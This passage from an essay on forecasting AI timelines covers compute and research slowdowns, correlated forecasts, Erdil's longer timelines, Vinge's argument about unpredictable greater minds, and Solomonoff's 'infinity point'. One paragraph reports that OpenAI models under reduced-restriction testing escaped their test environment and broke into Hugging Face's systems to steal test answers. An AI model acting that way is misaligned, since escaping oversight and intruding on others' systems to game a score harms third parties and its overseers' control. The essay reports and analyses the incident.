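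A break from trend would be harder to confirm early. Growth of 5% in 2027 would be weak evidence of one, because the American economy grew at about that rate in the late 1990s with the help of broadband internet. Growth of 17% in 2029 would be unmistakable, and measurement errors could not plausibly hide it. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.

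A forecast about what AI can do is much harder to check this way. Even if a company had an automated coder in 2028, or AI that outperformed top experts by 2030, the 2030 figures published in 2031 could still show output growing at its usual rate. Ordinary growth that year would refute a prediction of explosive growth by 2030, but it could not show whether the AI existed by the forecast date.

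## How several curves are combined into one date

Computing power, AI ability and economic output follow different curves, so forecasters who want a single date have to combine them.

The most direct way to combine the curves is to multiply them. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra multiplied the growth in computing power by the gains from better algorithms to get "effective compute", then estimated when it would reach the level AGI needs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that nobody knew this level, so she took a weighted average of five guesses. Her date fell in the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. Benjamin Todd's argument for a date around 2030 relies on when the growth in compute and research must slow down, so it doesn't require guessing how much compute AGI needs.

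### Todd's either-or argument

The October 2026 version of Todd's article for 80,000 Hours makes the strongest case for a date around 2030. It has three steps:

1. AI progress depends on computing power and research effort, and both are growing very fast.
2. Neither can keep growing at its present pace much beyond 2030.
3. By about 2028 to 2032, either AI will sustain its own progress or progress will slow.

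Todd supports the first step by noting that AI has improved steadily with each tenfold rise in training compute. Algorithms have improved too, but each discovery makes the next one harder, so a constant rate of improvement requires more and more researchers. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025. If it kept growing at that pace, it would have 300,000 in 2033.

The second step depends on several limits. Todd estimates that another hundredfold increase in training compute after 2028 would cost trillions of dollars. A shortage of lithography machines could slow the growth of computing power to about 1.5-fold a year from 2029, and new power plants take years to build. Todd thinks the research workforce can keep growing at its present pace until the end of the decade, but that its growth will probably slow in the early 2030s. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth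 in training compute and human labour to slow, before counting any research done by AI (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

These slowdowns would reinforce each other, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Todd estimates that two years of progress at the recent pace would take three to five years if only growth in computing power slowed, and five to seven if growth in the workforce slowed as well. AI could prevent the slowdowns by generating enough revenue to pay for the next round of chips and power plants, and by doing research itself.

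Todd gives very rough odds, assuming no major pause in AI development. He puts 40% on AI with transformative effects arriving within the next few years and 30% on it arriving more slowly but before 2036. The remaining 30% covers all other outcomes, including one in which AI excels at clearly defined tasks while people still do the messy work for decades. He warns that his estimates can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

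### A fork in the rate of progress

The years before a slowdown matter so much because effective compute grows faster in them. Suppose each tenfold rise in effective compute has the same chance, say 20%, of crossing the threshold to AGI. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it goes through log₁₀ 12 = 1.08 tenfold rises each year. If computing power and algorithms each improve only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 2.25-fold a year, which is 0.35 tenfold rises.

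| Yearly growth in effective compute | Tenfold rises a year | Yearly chance of crossing | Time to match two years at twelvefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-fold (the recent pace) | 1.08 | 21% | 2 years |
| 4.5-fold (only computing power slows) | 0.65 | 14% | 3.3 years |
| 2.25-fold (algorithms slow too) | 0.35 | 8% | 6.1 years |

The yearly chance of crossing the threshold falls to about a third of its earlier level. The last column agrees with Todd's estimates of three to five and five to seven years, so 2.25-fold growth reasonably approximates the slowdown he has in mind. If twelvefold growth lasted through 2030, the chance of crossing the threshold in those four years would be 62%. The next four years, at 2.25-fold growth, would add only 10 percentage points.

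Todd's own odds imply a smaller drop in the yearly chance. If his fast scenario covers the three years to the end of 2029, its 40% is about 16% a year. If that scenario doesn't happen, the slower one has half of the remaining 60% over the next six years, or about 11% a year. The yearly chance therefore falls by about a third, not two-thirds. The scenarios are defined too loosely for this difference to mean much, but they give 2030 less importance than the either-or wording suggests.

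Even the sharp version of the argument doesn't require a singularity in 2030. AI could start to improve less each year, or it could make up for just the missing chips and researchers, which would keep progress at its old exponential pace. Runaway progress would require a strong enough research feedback loop, which is a separate claim. Outcomes in between are also possible. For example, AI could earn trillions of dollars but remain a poor researcher, in which case companies could pay for more chips but would still have to wait for the factories to be built.

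### Curves that share causes

For growth to last until 2030, several inputs have to last too. Suppose money, chips, electricity and data each have an 80% chance of lasting that long. If they are independent, the chance that all four last is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If either all four last or all four fail, it is 80%. The middle row of the table assumes a 15% risk of an event that would stop all four, such as a collapse in funding, and otherwise treats them as independent.

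| Relation between the four inputs | All four last | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.2% |
| One shared risk of 15% | 67% | 15% |
| Stand or fall together | 80% | 20% |

Shared causes therefore make it more likely that all four trends continue, and also that all four stop. A forecaster who multiplies the four separate probabilities underestimates the chance that all four continue and greatly underestimates the chance that all four stop.

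The real inputs share causes. Revenue from AI pays for both chips and power, and investors supply the rest because they expect more revenue. A war could also break several trends at once. In February 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories, and data centres would then have to rely on the chips already installed. But some inputs limit each other, because the more chips companies can buy, the sooner they run short of electricity.

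Algorithms and computing power may be linked too, so a forecaster who slows one curve and leaves the other alone could get the wrong date. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power. In their model, the growth rate of algorithms settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute for experiments. METR's time horizons then follow the rule

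growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant and both rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. The date at which AI can do one-month tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate the delay was seven years, because AI would reach that milestone later and so spend more of the wait in the slow period.

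As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms across sizes. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the families. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers did not consider the evidence decisive.

Results from 2026 do not fit the rule well. In the data up to 2025, OpenAI's compute and METR's time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Time horizons now double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year, while spending on compute at OpenAI and Anthropic grows only three- to fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. Better chips explain only part of the difference. Something else, such as reinforcement learning or AI's help with research, must have sped up progress.

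A compute slowdown might therefore delay AI by less than Whitfill and colleagues calculated. METR's researchers, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expected it to slow the growth of time horizons only "somewhat", because companies would invest more in algorithms. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, goes further and gives a good chance that AI could accelerate its own progress without additional hardware. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes this cannot happen, so it can't be used to decide which of Todd's scenarios is more likely.

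### What agreement between forecasts is worth

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its three methods, based on time horizons, revenue and programmers' speed-ups, gave surprisingly similar dates for an automated coder. The group took this as a somewhat encouraging sign. How encouraging it is depends on whether the methods make the same mistakes. If n methods each have a typical error s, and r is the correlation between the errors of any two, the typical error of their average is

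s × √((1 + (n − 1) · r) / n)

If three methods are each typically wrong by 24 months, their average is typically wrong by 14 months when the errors are unrelated (r = 0). When the errors are closely related (r = 0.8), the average is typically wrong by 22 months, so using three methods instead of one barely reduces the error.

The project's methods shared a model of effective compute, the same three forecasters chose the inputs, and much of the recent evidence came from Anthropic. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Eli Lifland had seen the output of the simple speed-up model before settling on his. Kokotajlo also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027,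 and at 60%, in early 2028. He found the convergence interesting, but the same group had written the scenario.

The dates from the three methods agreed, but METR's report on Anthropic soon exposed an error they shared. The model behind the methods had underestimated how quickly AI would speed up research, giving less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the report implied.

Forecasts by different people can overlap in the same way. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten) gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He writes that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and he has helped write its blog (*AI Futures blogging and AMA*, Astral Codex Ten). Todd uses the project's forecasts of computing power and programming speed. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes how she based a forecast for the end of 2026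 on METR's trend, and she now works at METR. These forecasters use their own judgement, but their forecasts are not four independent pieces of evidence.

A flaw in METR's measurements could therefore throw off several forecasts at once. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that AI could complete real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for unclear or unsolvable tasks. Time horizons extrapolated from METR's scale were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would amount to about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. Any forecast that used METR's times as real working times would be early by that much, and by more if the gap kept growing.

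The November move towards 2027 also had a common source. Mowshowitz describes many people revising their dates in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Their revisions make sense if the report is right, but the number of people who revised adds little to the evidence in the report.

### Why so many studies end in 2030

Researchers often choose 2030 before they begin their analysis. The year is part of the question in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, in Epoch's later report for Google DeepMind and in Todd's article. Epoch AI also projected how many models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, and the main electricity forecasts use the same year. OpenAI's spending projections end in 2030, so Whitfill and colleagues had to assume that growth would continue afterwards at its 2029–2030 rate.

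Researchers who ask whether growth can last until 2030 can only establish a minimum for how long it can last. If the true limit were 2034, they would correctly answer yes, and so would researchers who asked about 2032. Neither answer would mean that anything happens in the chosen year. Several studies can therefore give the impression that many trends converge in 2030 because the researchers chose the same round number as their end date.

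Todd's window has a better basis, because he derives it from the limits on growth. But those limits do not all take effect in the same year. Chip production may slow from 2029, while the supply of researchers may last into the early 2030s. The evidence supports a period of several years in which growth becomes harder to sustain, and 2030 is a convenient label for the middle of that period.

### New drivers, gradual slowdowns and deliberate pauses

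Researchers might find new ways to improve AI before the old ones run out. In 2024, when larger pretraining runs seemed to be bringing smaller gains, companies began training models to reason. Todd writes that a new driver like this has appeared every one or two years, and he expects at least one more by 2030. He attributes these discoveries to growing investment, so they should become rarer if investment slows. His argument would be weaker if a new method needed little extra compute or research.

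This objection grew stronger in 2026. AI agents became far more useful, and Epoch AI found that the capacity to run them had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. Useful work can therefore grow faster than the supply of chips for a time. But reinforcement learning, which drove much of this progress, has little room left to grow faster than total training compute.

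The slowdown may also be too gradual for any year to stand out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will want to see returns from each expansion before paying for the next, and that larger expansions take longer. Companies can rent chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year, but a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch estimated that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait, so a trillion-dollar cluster that the old trend would produce around 2030 would arrive around 2035.

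Suppose yearly growth in effective compute falls in steps from 12-fold to 8, 5, 3.5 and then 2.25. If each tenfold rise has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, the yearly chance falls from 21% to 18%, 14%, 11% and 8%. The change is then spread over several years instead of coming at a single date. Todd also expects progress to slow gradually. There is no sign of the slowdown yet in the spending figures for 2026. OpenAI's spending on compute had grown about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025 and was growing threefold a year by autumn 2026.

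Governments or companies could also decide to slow AI down. Todd's odds exclude a major pause, and in August the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. To predict what will actually happen, one has to multiply the probabilities by the chance that no such slowdown occurs. For example, a 25% chance of a pause long enough to rule out Todd's fast scenario would lower that scenario's probability from 40% to 30%.

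The forecasts could make a pause more likely. In November, Lifland and colleagues used their new dates to call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They consider this urgent because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. If their warning led to a pause, the predicted AI would not arrive in 2027, and we could infer little from the missed date about whether it had been technically possible.

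### The case for longer timelines

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 study of explosive growth, expects AI to take much longer. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) put his median for fully automating remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. He had moved closer to the others since an earlier discussion, *AI Timelines*, in which his median for a similar milestone was 40 years, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo.

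Erdil started from revenue, which he considered more reliable than impressions of how clever AI seems. He estimated that people doing remote work earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But Nvidia's revenue had been rising by a roughly constant amount each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was falling. Growth had also slowed for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but grew about a tenth as fast after the dotcom boom.

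He thought the growth rate of AI revenue might fall by about 30% with each doubling. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. All seven doublings would take seven years at a constant growth rate, but 26 years if the rate falls by 30% each time.

AI companies' revenue growth then sped up in 2025 instead of slowing, and it reached a rate of 5.5-fold a year in the first nine months of 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that forecasters with strong track records expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Erdil based his forecast on Nvidia and on decades of growth, so two strong years do not refute it, but the slowdown he expected has not appeared in AI companies'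 revenue.

Erdil also doubted that AI could greatly speed up its own research before it had automated much of the economy. He expected shortages of computing power and real-world data to hinder this, and he thought research involved far more than writing code. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, counts against this view. But according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration.

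Other evidence from 2026 supports Erdil's doubts about research, including the short real tasks at OpenAI and Google and the models' weak results on Epoch's own work. Erdil allowed about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for several months within the next decade while the stock of chips no more than doubled. The doubling at Anthropic is far short of tenfold, and it happened while the supply of chips was still growing fast.

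## Whether crossing the threshold would make the future unpredictable

Even if AI beyond human ability arrived around 2030, people might still foresee much of what came next, because some things are much easier to forecast than others. Astronomers calculate eclipses centuries in advance, while weather forecasts become random after about 15 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Anyone who calls the future unpredictable therefore has to specify which events they mean, how far ahead those events are, who is forecasting them and how well a simple guess would do.

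In 1998 Robin Hanson collected replies to Vinge from about a dozen scientists, philosophers and science-fiction writers. One of them, the physicist Michael Nielsen, suggested that to call the future predictable, a forecaster only needs grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely.

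The Brier score puts a number on this. It is the average of (p − x)², where p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If events of some kind happen 20% of the time, a person who always answers 20% will score 0.16. One can then define a forecaster's skill as

skill = 1 − forecaster's score / score of the simple guess

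A forecaster who scores 0.12 has a skill of 25%. Events a given distance in the future are unpredictable for a forecaster whose skill at that distance is zero.

### Vinge's argument about greater minds

Vinge met the problem as a writer. He once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, quotes Vinge's recollection of the letter. His later argument about the singularity has roughly this form:

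1. Minds greater than ours will shape events.
2. We cannot foresee what greater minds will choose.
3. Therefore we cannot foresee events.

Vinge's main argument that greater-than-human minds would be unpredictable was a comparison with animals. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines that ran such tests at far higher speeds would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals.

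He also distinguished between a mind that thinks faster than ours and one that thinks better. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. The comparison with animals supports his argument only for minds that think better. If an AI thought as people do but a million times faster, people could not keep up with it, but they could still follow its reasoning afterwards.

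In slides for a later talk, Vinge (2005) made a weaker claim than he had in 1993. He described what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", without requiring anything to become infinite. He also allowed that the transition might take years and that people might disagree about when it began and ended. This is much easier to defend than the claim that the future would be completely unpredictable, but it leaves room for useful forecasts about what follows the singularity.

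Several of the 1998 respondents questioned how much greater minds would shape events. The philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Nielsen doubted that very intelligent machines would necessarily want to run everything, pointing out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. If such machines kept to a few areas, the rest of human life would remain about as predictable as before.

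More's objection is strongest for the first years after such an AI appears and weakens as AI systems take over the work of the people and companies that were slowing them down. Nielsen's objection depends on the machines' goals, which are also the central issue in the best-known reply to Vinge.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who could predict its exact moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers were weaker players than their machine, so they could not predict its exact moves without running it. They still knew that its moves would be aimed at winning, and could be confident that it would beat an ordinary player.

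*Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary chess program that moves at random. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an onlooker with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. The imaginary program picks its moves using exactly the onlooker's probabilities. The onlooker has the same forecast of the next move for both programs but expects Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose. An unexpected move by Deep Blue probably has an advantage that the onlooker missed, while an unexpected move by the random program is probably a blunder.

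People can therefore be confident of the result even if they are unsure of every choice a greater mind will make along the way. The third step of Vinge's argument does not follow from the second alone, because people who cannot predict the choices may still be able to predict the events.

The reply works in chess because the onlooker knows that Deep Blue is built to win. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *Belief in Intelligence*. A visitor being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn, but can predict that they will reach the airport. If the visitor didn't know where the friend was going, knowing that the friend drives well wouldn't help the visitor predict where they would end up.

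Chess also limits what the players can do. Yudkowsky discusses this in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), which describes agents whose possible strategies we cannot all imagine. A novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do, but knows that it will follow the rules of the game. An AI acting in the world isn't restricted to a fixed set of moves, so how it reaches its goal may matter to people more than the goal itself.

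An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows the difference between predicting an AI's goal and predicting its actions. According to Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with safety restrictions deliberately reduced. The models escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. The intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over several days. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, pointed out that the models never departed from the goal of scoring as highly as possible. An observer who knew that goal could have predicted that the models would seek a high score, but not necessarily that they would break into Hugging Face, which was what mattered to that company.

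The chess reply is also of little help with contests between equals. If two superhuman programs play each other, an onlooker can predict that the game will be excellent but not who will win. A world with several powerful AI systems working for rival companies or governments might be hard to forecast for the same reason, even if everyone knew each system's goals.

### What goals and physical limits allow us to foresee

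The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also replied to Vinge in 1998, thought people might know a superintelligence's goals because people would choose them. The superintelligence would then reshape the world to suit its creators' values, and a forecaster could list the few sets of values they were likely to have. Bostrom compared the resulting futures to tracks, each leading to a different end state. He also thought some predictions would hold on almost any track, such as the spread of machines into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

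Bostrom admitted that a superintelligence's creators might give it the wrong goals by mistake. His forecast therefore depends on whether companies can give an AI the goals they intend, which they cannot yet do reliably. Even if the AI had the right goals, people might not be able to work out which arrangement of the world would best satisfy those goals.

A forecaster who didn't know an AI's final goal could still infer something about its behavior. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer who found it could infer that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the machine was for. Energy and materials are useful for almost any goal, so the forecaster could expect most powerful agents to acquire them.

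Hanson objected to the comparison with animals. In his view, goldfish do not understand people because goldfish cannot think abstractly at all. He argued that a greater mind could explain to people much of what it was doing, because people can think abstractly and have general languages for describing minds unlike their own. He expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp wall. His argument gives more support to the claim that people could understand a superintelligence after the event than to the claim that they could predict it, since a student can follow a proof that they could never have found.

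Physical laws also rule out some futures, whatever the machines' goals. Nielsen's examples of what these laws forbid included sending signals faster than light and copying an unknown quantum state. Physicists proved in 1982 that such copying is impossible, using facts known since the 1920s, so people may be able to find further limits before any superintelligence exists. He conceded that these limits are of little help in predicting how societies and economies will develop, which is what most people want to know.

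Even a superintelligence would, like people, fail to foresee some parts of the future, because small measurement errors can grow quickly. AI Impacts calculated that when a pinball bounces between round disks, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240-million-fold and is as large as the disks. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

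In the same collection, Yudkowsky took a far more radical view than in his later writing on chess. He argued that people reason about life after the singularity using familiar assumptions, such as limited resources and conflicting goals, and that none of these need hold then. His answer to what life would be like was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Bostrom pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the consequences of superintelligence, nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of building it to another.

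### Popper's argument and why it names no date

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general argument against predicting history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what they will discover later, because predicting a discovery in full would mean making it now. Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history insofar as it depends on new knowledge.

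Popper applied this to calculating machines as well as people. An AI far more capable than us might predict our discoveries but could not fully predict its own. Popper still thought some forecasting was possible, such as economists' predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

Popper's argument does not depend on an intelligence greater than ours, and it applied in 1900 as much as it will in 2030. People in 1900 could not have described the transistor or its effects, but they could forecast many other things, such as the next year's population. The argument therefore gives no reason to single out 2030. Faster research could still make prediction harder, because more of the discoveries that matter would be made in any given period.

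### A forecast horizon that moves

One can estimate how much worse forecasting would get by assuming that forecasters can see a fixed number of doublings in AI ability ahead, n. If ability doubles every d years, their horizon is n · d years. When progress becomes twice as fast, d halves and so does the horizon.

The next table is based on the assumptions that forecasters can predict four doublings ahead and that AI ability now doubles once a year. In the second column, ability keeps doubling once a year. In the third, the number of doublings per year doubles every five years. In the last, ability grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity after ten years.

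| Years from now | Steady exponential growth | Pace doubles every five years | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 3.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 5 | 4 years | 1.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 9 | 4 years | 1.1 years | 0.3 years |
| 10 | 4 years | 0.9 years | Zero |
| 20 | 4 years | 0.2 years | Formula has failed |

If growth is steadily exponential and each doubling changes the world by about the same amount, the horizon never gets closer, so exponential growth alone gives no reason to expect the future to become harder to foresee. If later doublings bring larger changes, the horizon does get closer, but gradually, as in the third column.

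Only hyperbolic growth produces a fixed date that forecasters can never see past. In this example, they can always see about a third of the way to the singularity. For AI research to follow such a curve, the feedback loop would have to accelerate without the delays that real research involves. The last two columns nearly match for the first five years, so forecasters who noticed their horizon shrinking could not tell whether it would ever reach zero.

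The period over which AI progress can be forecast may already have shortened. For a forecaster who can see ten doublings ahead, it fell from 5.8 years to three as the doubling time of METR's time horizons fell from seven months to 3.6. A three-year limit does not mark the start of a new era, and halving the doubling time again would halve the limit again.

The loss of foresight could be larger, because the random shocks in Farmer and Lafond's model grow with the rate of improvement. By their formula, with ten years of past data, doubling that rate would give a forecast about 3.7 years ahead the same typical error that a ten-year forecast had before, so the forecast horizon would shrink by more than half.

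These horizons apply to AI ability. A forecaster who cannot predict what AI will be able to do in three years could still predict the number of pensioners in 2040 quite well, because most of them are already alive. The horizon also depends on the forecaster. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 respondents, preferred the term "concept horizon" for this reason. He thought most people already understood the development of civilisation so poorly that, for them, the point had arrived long ago.

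### How one could measure it

Researchers could test whether the forecasting horizon is shrinking by collecting forecasts made a fixed time in advance, such as one year and five years, and comparing their skill from year to year. The questions would have to be of the same kind each time, because harder questions could make the world look less predictable. If the future became unpredictable in 2030, five-year forecasts made in 2026 should have no skill, while one-year forecasts made at the same time could still be good. The five-year results would not be available until 2031, after the supposed transition.

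In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest in forecasting world events that no AI had won before. In an earlier round, people had taken the top two places and an AI the third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus also matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. Chance could easily account for the last gap. Individually, four of the professionals still beat every AI system.

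A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, a test that includes questions from prediction markets and about published data. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several AI systems performed statistically on par with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The institute last collected predictions from superforecasters in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

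The contests compare human forecasters with AI ones, so they don't measure whether the world is becoming harder to predict. Both groups could get worse together without changing the gap between them. The Metaculus Cup also covers only about four months, which is too short to reveal a limit on prediction several years away. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this rigorously.

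Forecasting contests suggest that some people can foresee events further ahead than others. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Taken at face value, their horizon is five times as long, which is enough to offset a fivefold increase in the pace of change. AI is making forecasts of this quality cheap. Superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week to answer a question, while one start-up's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Any future in which AI speeds up events will therefore also have better forecasters, but Vinge's argument is about what unaided people can foresee.

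There is a limit to how far ahead better forecasters can predict. If some social events are chaotic in the way weather is, more intelligence will do little to help anyone predict them further ahead. AI forecasters could help locate this limit, because a question they still can't forecast well after years of improvement is more likely to be truly unpredictable.

### The 2026 dispute over whether it has begun

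In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, said humanity was only "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk repeated on X on 22 July that the singularity had begun, and Sam Altman's podcast interview appeared three days later. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took Altman to mean that AI could now improve itself, bringing rapid progress that might be hard to control.

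Gary Marcus objected that neither Altman nor Musk had defined "singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he went through several possible meanings and rejected each one. People could still switch AI off, they had not merged with it, and it did not far surpass every human expert. He also wrote that he did not think the future had become unpredictable yet. He gave little support for this last claim, citing only a post by an entrepreneur who dismissed the talk of a singularity as publicity.

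Altman's forecasts are better evidence on this point. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was already "past the event horizon". According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, the essay also predicted that AI would produce novel scientific insights by 2026 and that robots doing physical work would be commonplace by 2027. The first prediction came true. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. If the future had already become unpredictable in 2025, Altman could have been right about 2026 only by luck.

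Altman's essay describes progress as "one smooth curve" and does not claim that the future has become unpredictable. Altman found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, but he expected life during the transition to feel "impressive but manageable". It is as if the period people can predict were gradually getting shorter. A word for a threshold seems to add little to this description, and Altman himself says that no one moment was the tipping point.

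Bostrom reads the event horizon differently. In remarks quoted by The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he said that someone who falls into a large black hole notices nothing special on crossing its boundary, although they can never return. On this reading, a society could lose the ability to stop AI while still making good forecasts, so forecasting errors would not reveal the loss. Anil Seth told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight.

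Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed. According to Shivam, Russell noted that Altman had said only a month earlier that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. That forecast extends almost two years past the day Altman announced the singularity.

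## How earlier dated predictions have fared

A dated prediction of a technological singularity usually contains three claims: that some input, such as computing power, will keep growing at a given rate, that machines will be able to do a certain thing by a certain year, and that society will then change greatly. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about the others, so it is best to grade them separately.

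### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

Ray Solomonoff was an American researcher who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI began as a field. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described a research feedback loop much like the ones forecasters use today. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines as capable as people, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. Then

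dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Here R is the fraction of a whole community that a year's spending would buy at the starting price. The second equation means that computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers work on it. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that the human community alone would halve the price every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, it grows at a rate proportional to its square, as in the 1960 population formula, and reaches infinity at a finite date.

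To find the date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten halvings over 40 years would bring this down to about $10,000, so 10,000 artificial computer scientists would cost $100 million in 2025. If someone then spent $10 million a year on them, R would be 0.1 and c would become infinite after about 11 years, in 2036. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought the community could still grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

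Solomonoff's predicted price for 2025 was close. An H100 chip costs about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is one common estimate for the brain. In an afterthought, Solomonoff wrote that his 1985 price might be three to ten times too low, which would put the 2025 price between $30,000 and $100,000.

His dates for what machines could do were much vaguer. He thought a general theory of problem solving would probably take 2 to 25 years. Machines that could improve themselves and read almost any English text would take another five to ten years, and near-human ability in fields such as mathematics and science would take a few years more. These estimates put near-human ability between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s. AI reached that level in mathematics slightly later, and the general theory he expected did not come first. 80,000 Hours reports that AI solved hundreds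 of important mathematical problems in October 2026.

Solomonoff also predicted that a scientific community a hundred times larger could produce a century's worth of inventions in a single year. He listed relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear bombs and computers as examples of what people would have to absorb. That prediction remains open until 2036.

### Moravec and the price of a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec also used the price of computing to predict when human-level machines would arrive, and he recorded how his estimates changed. The table is based on his account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

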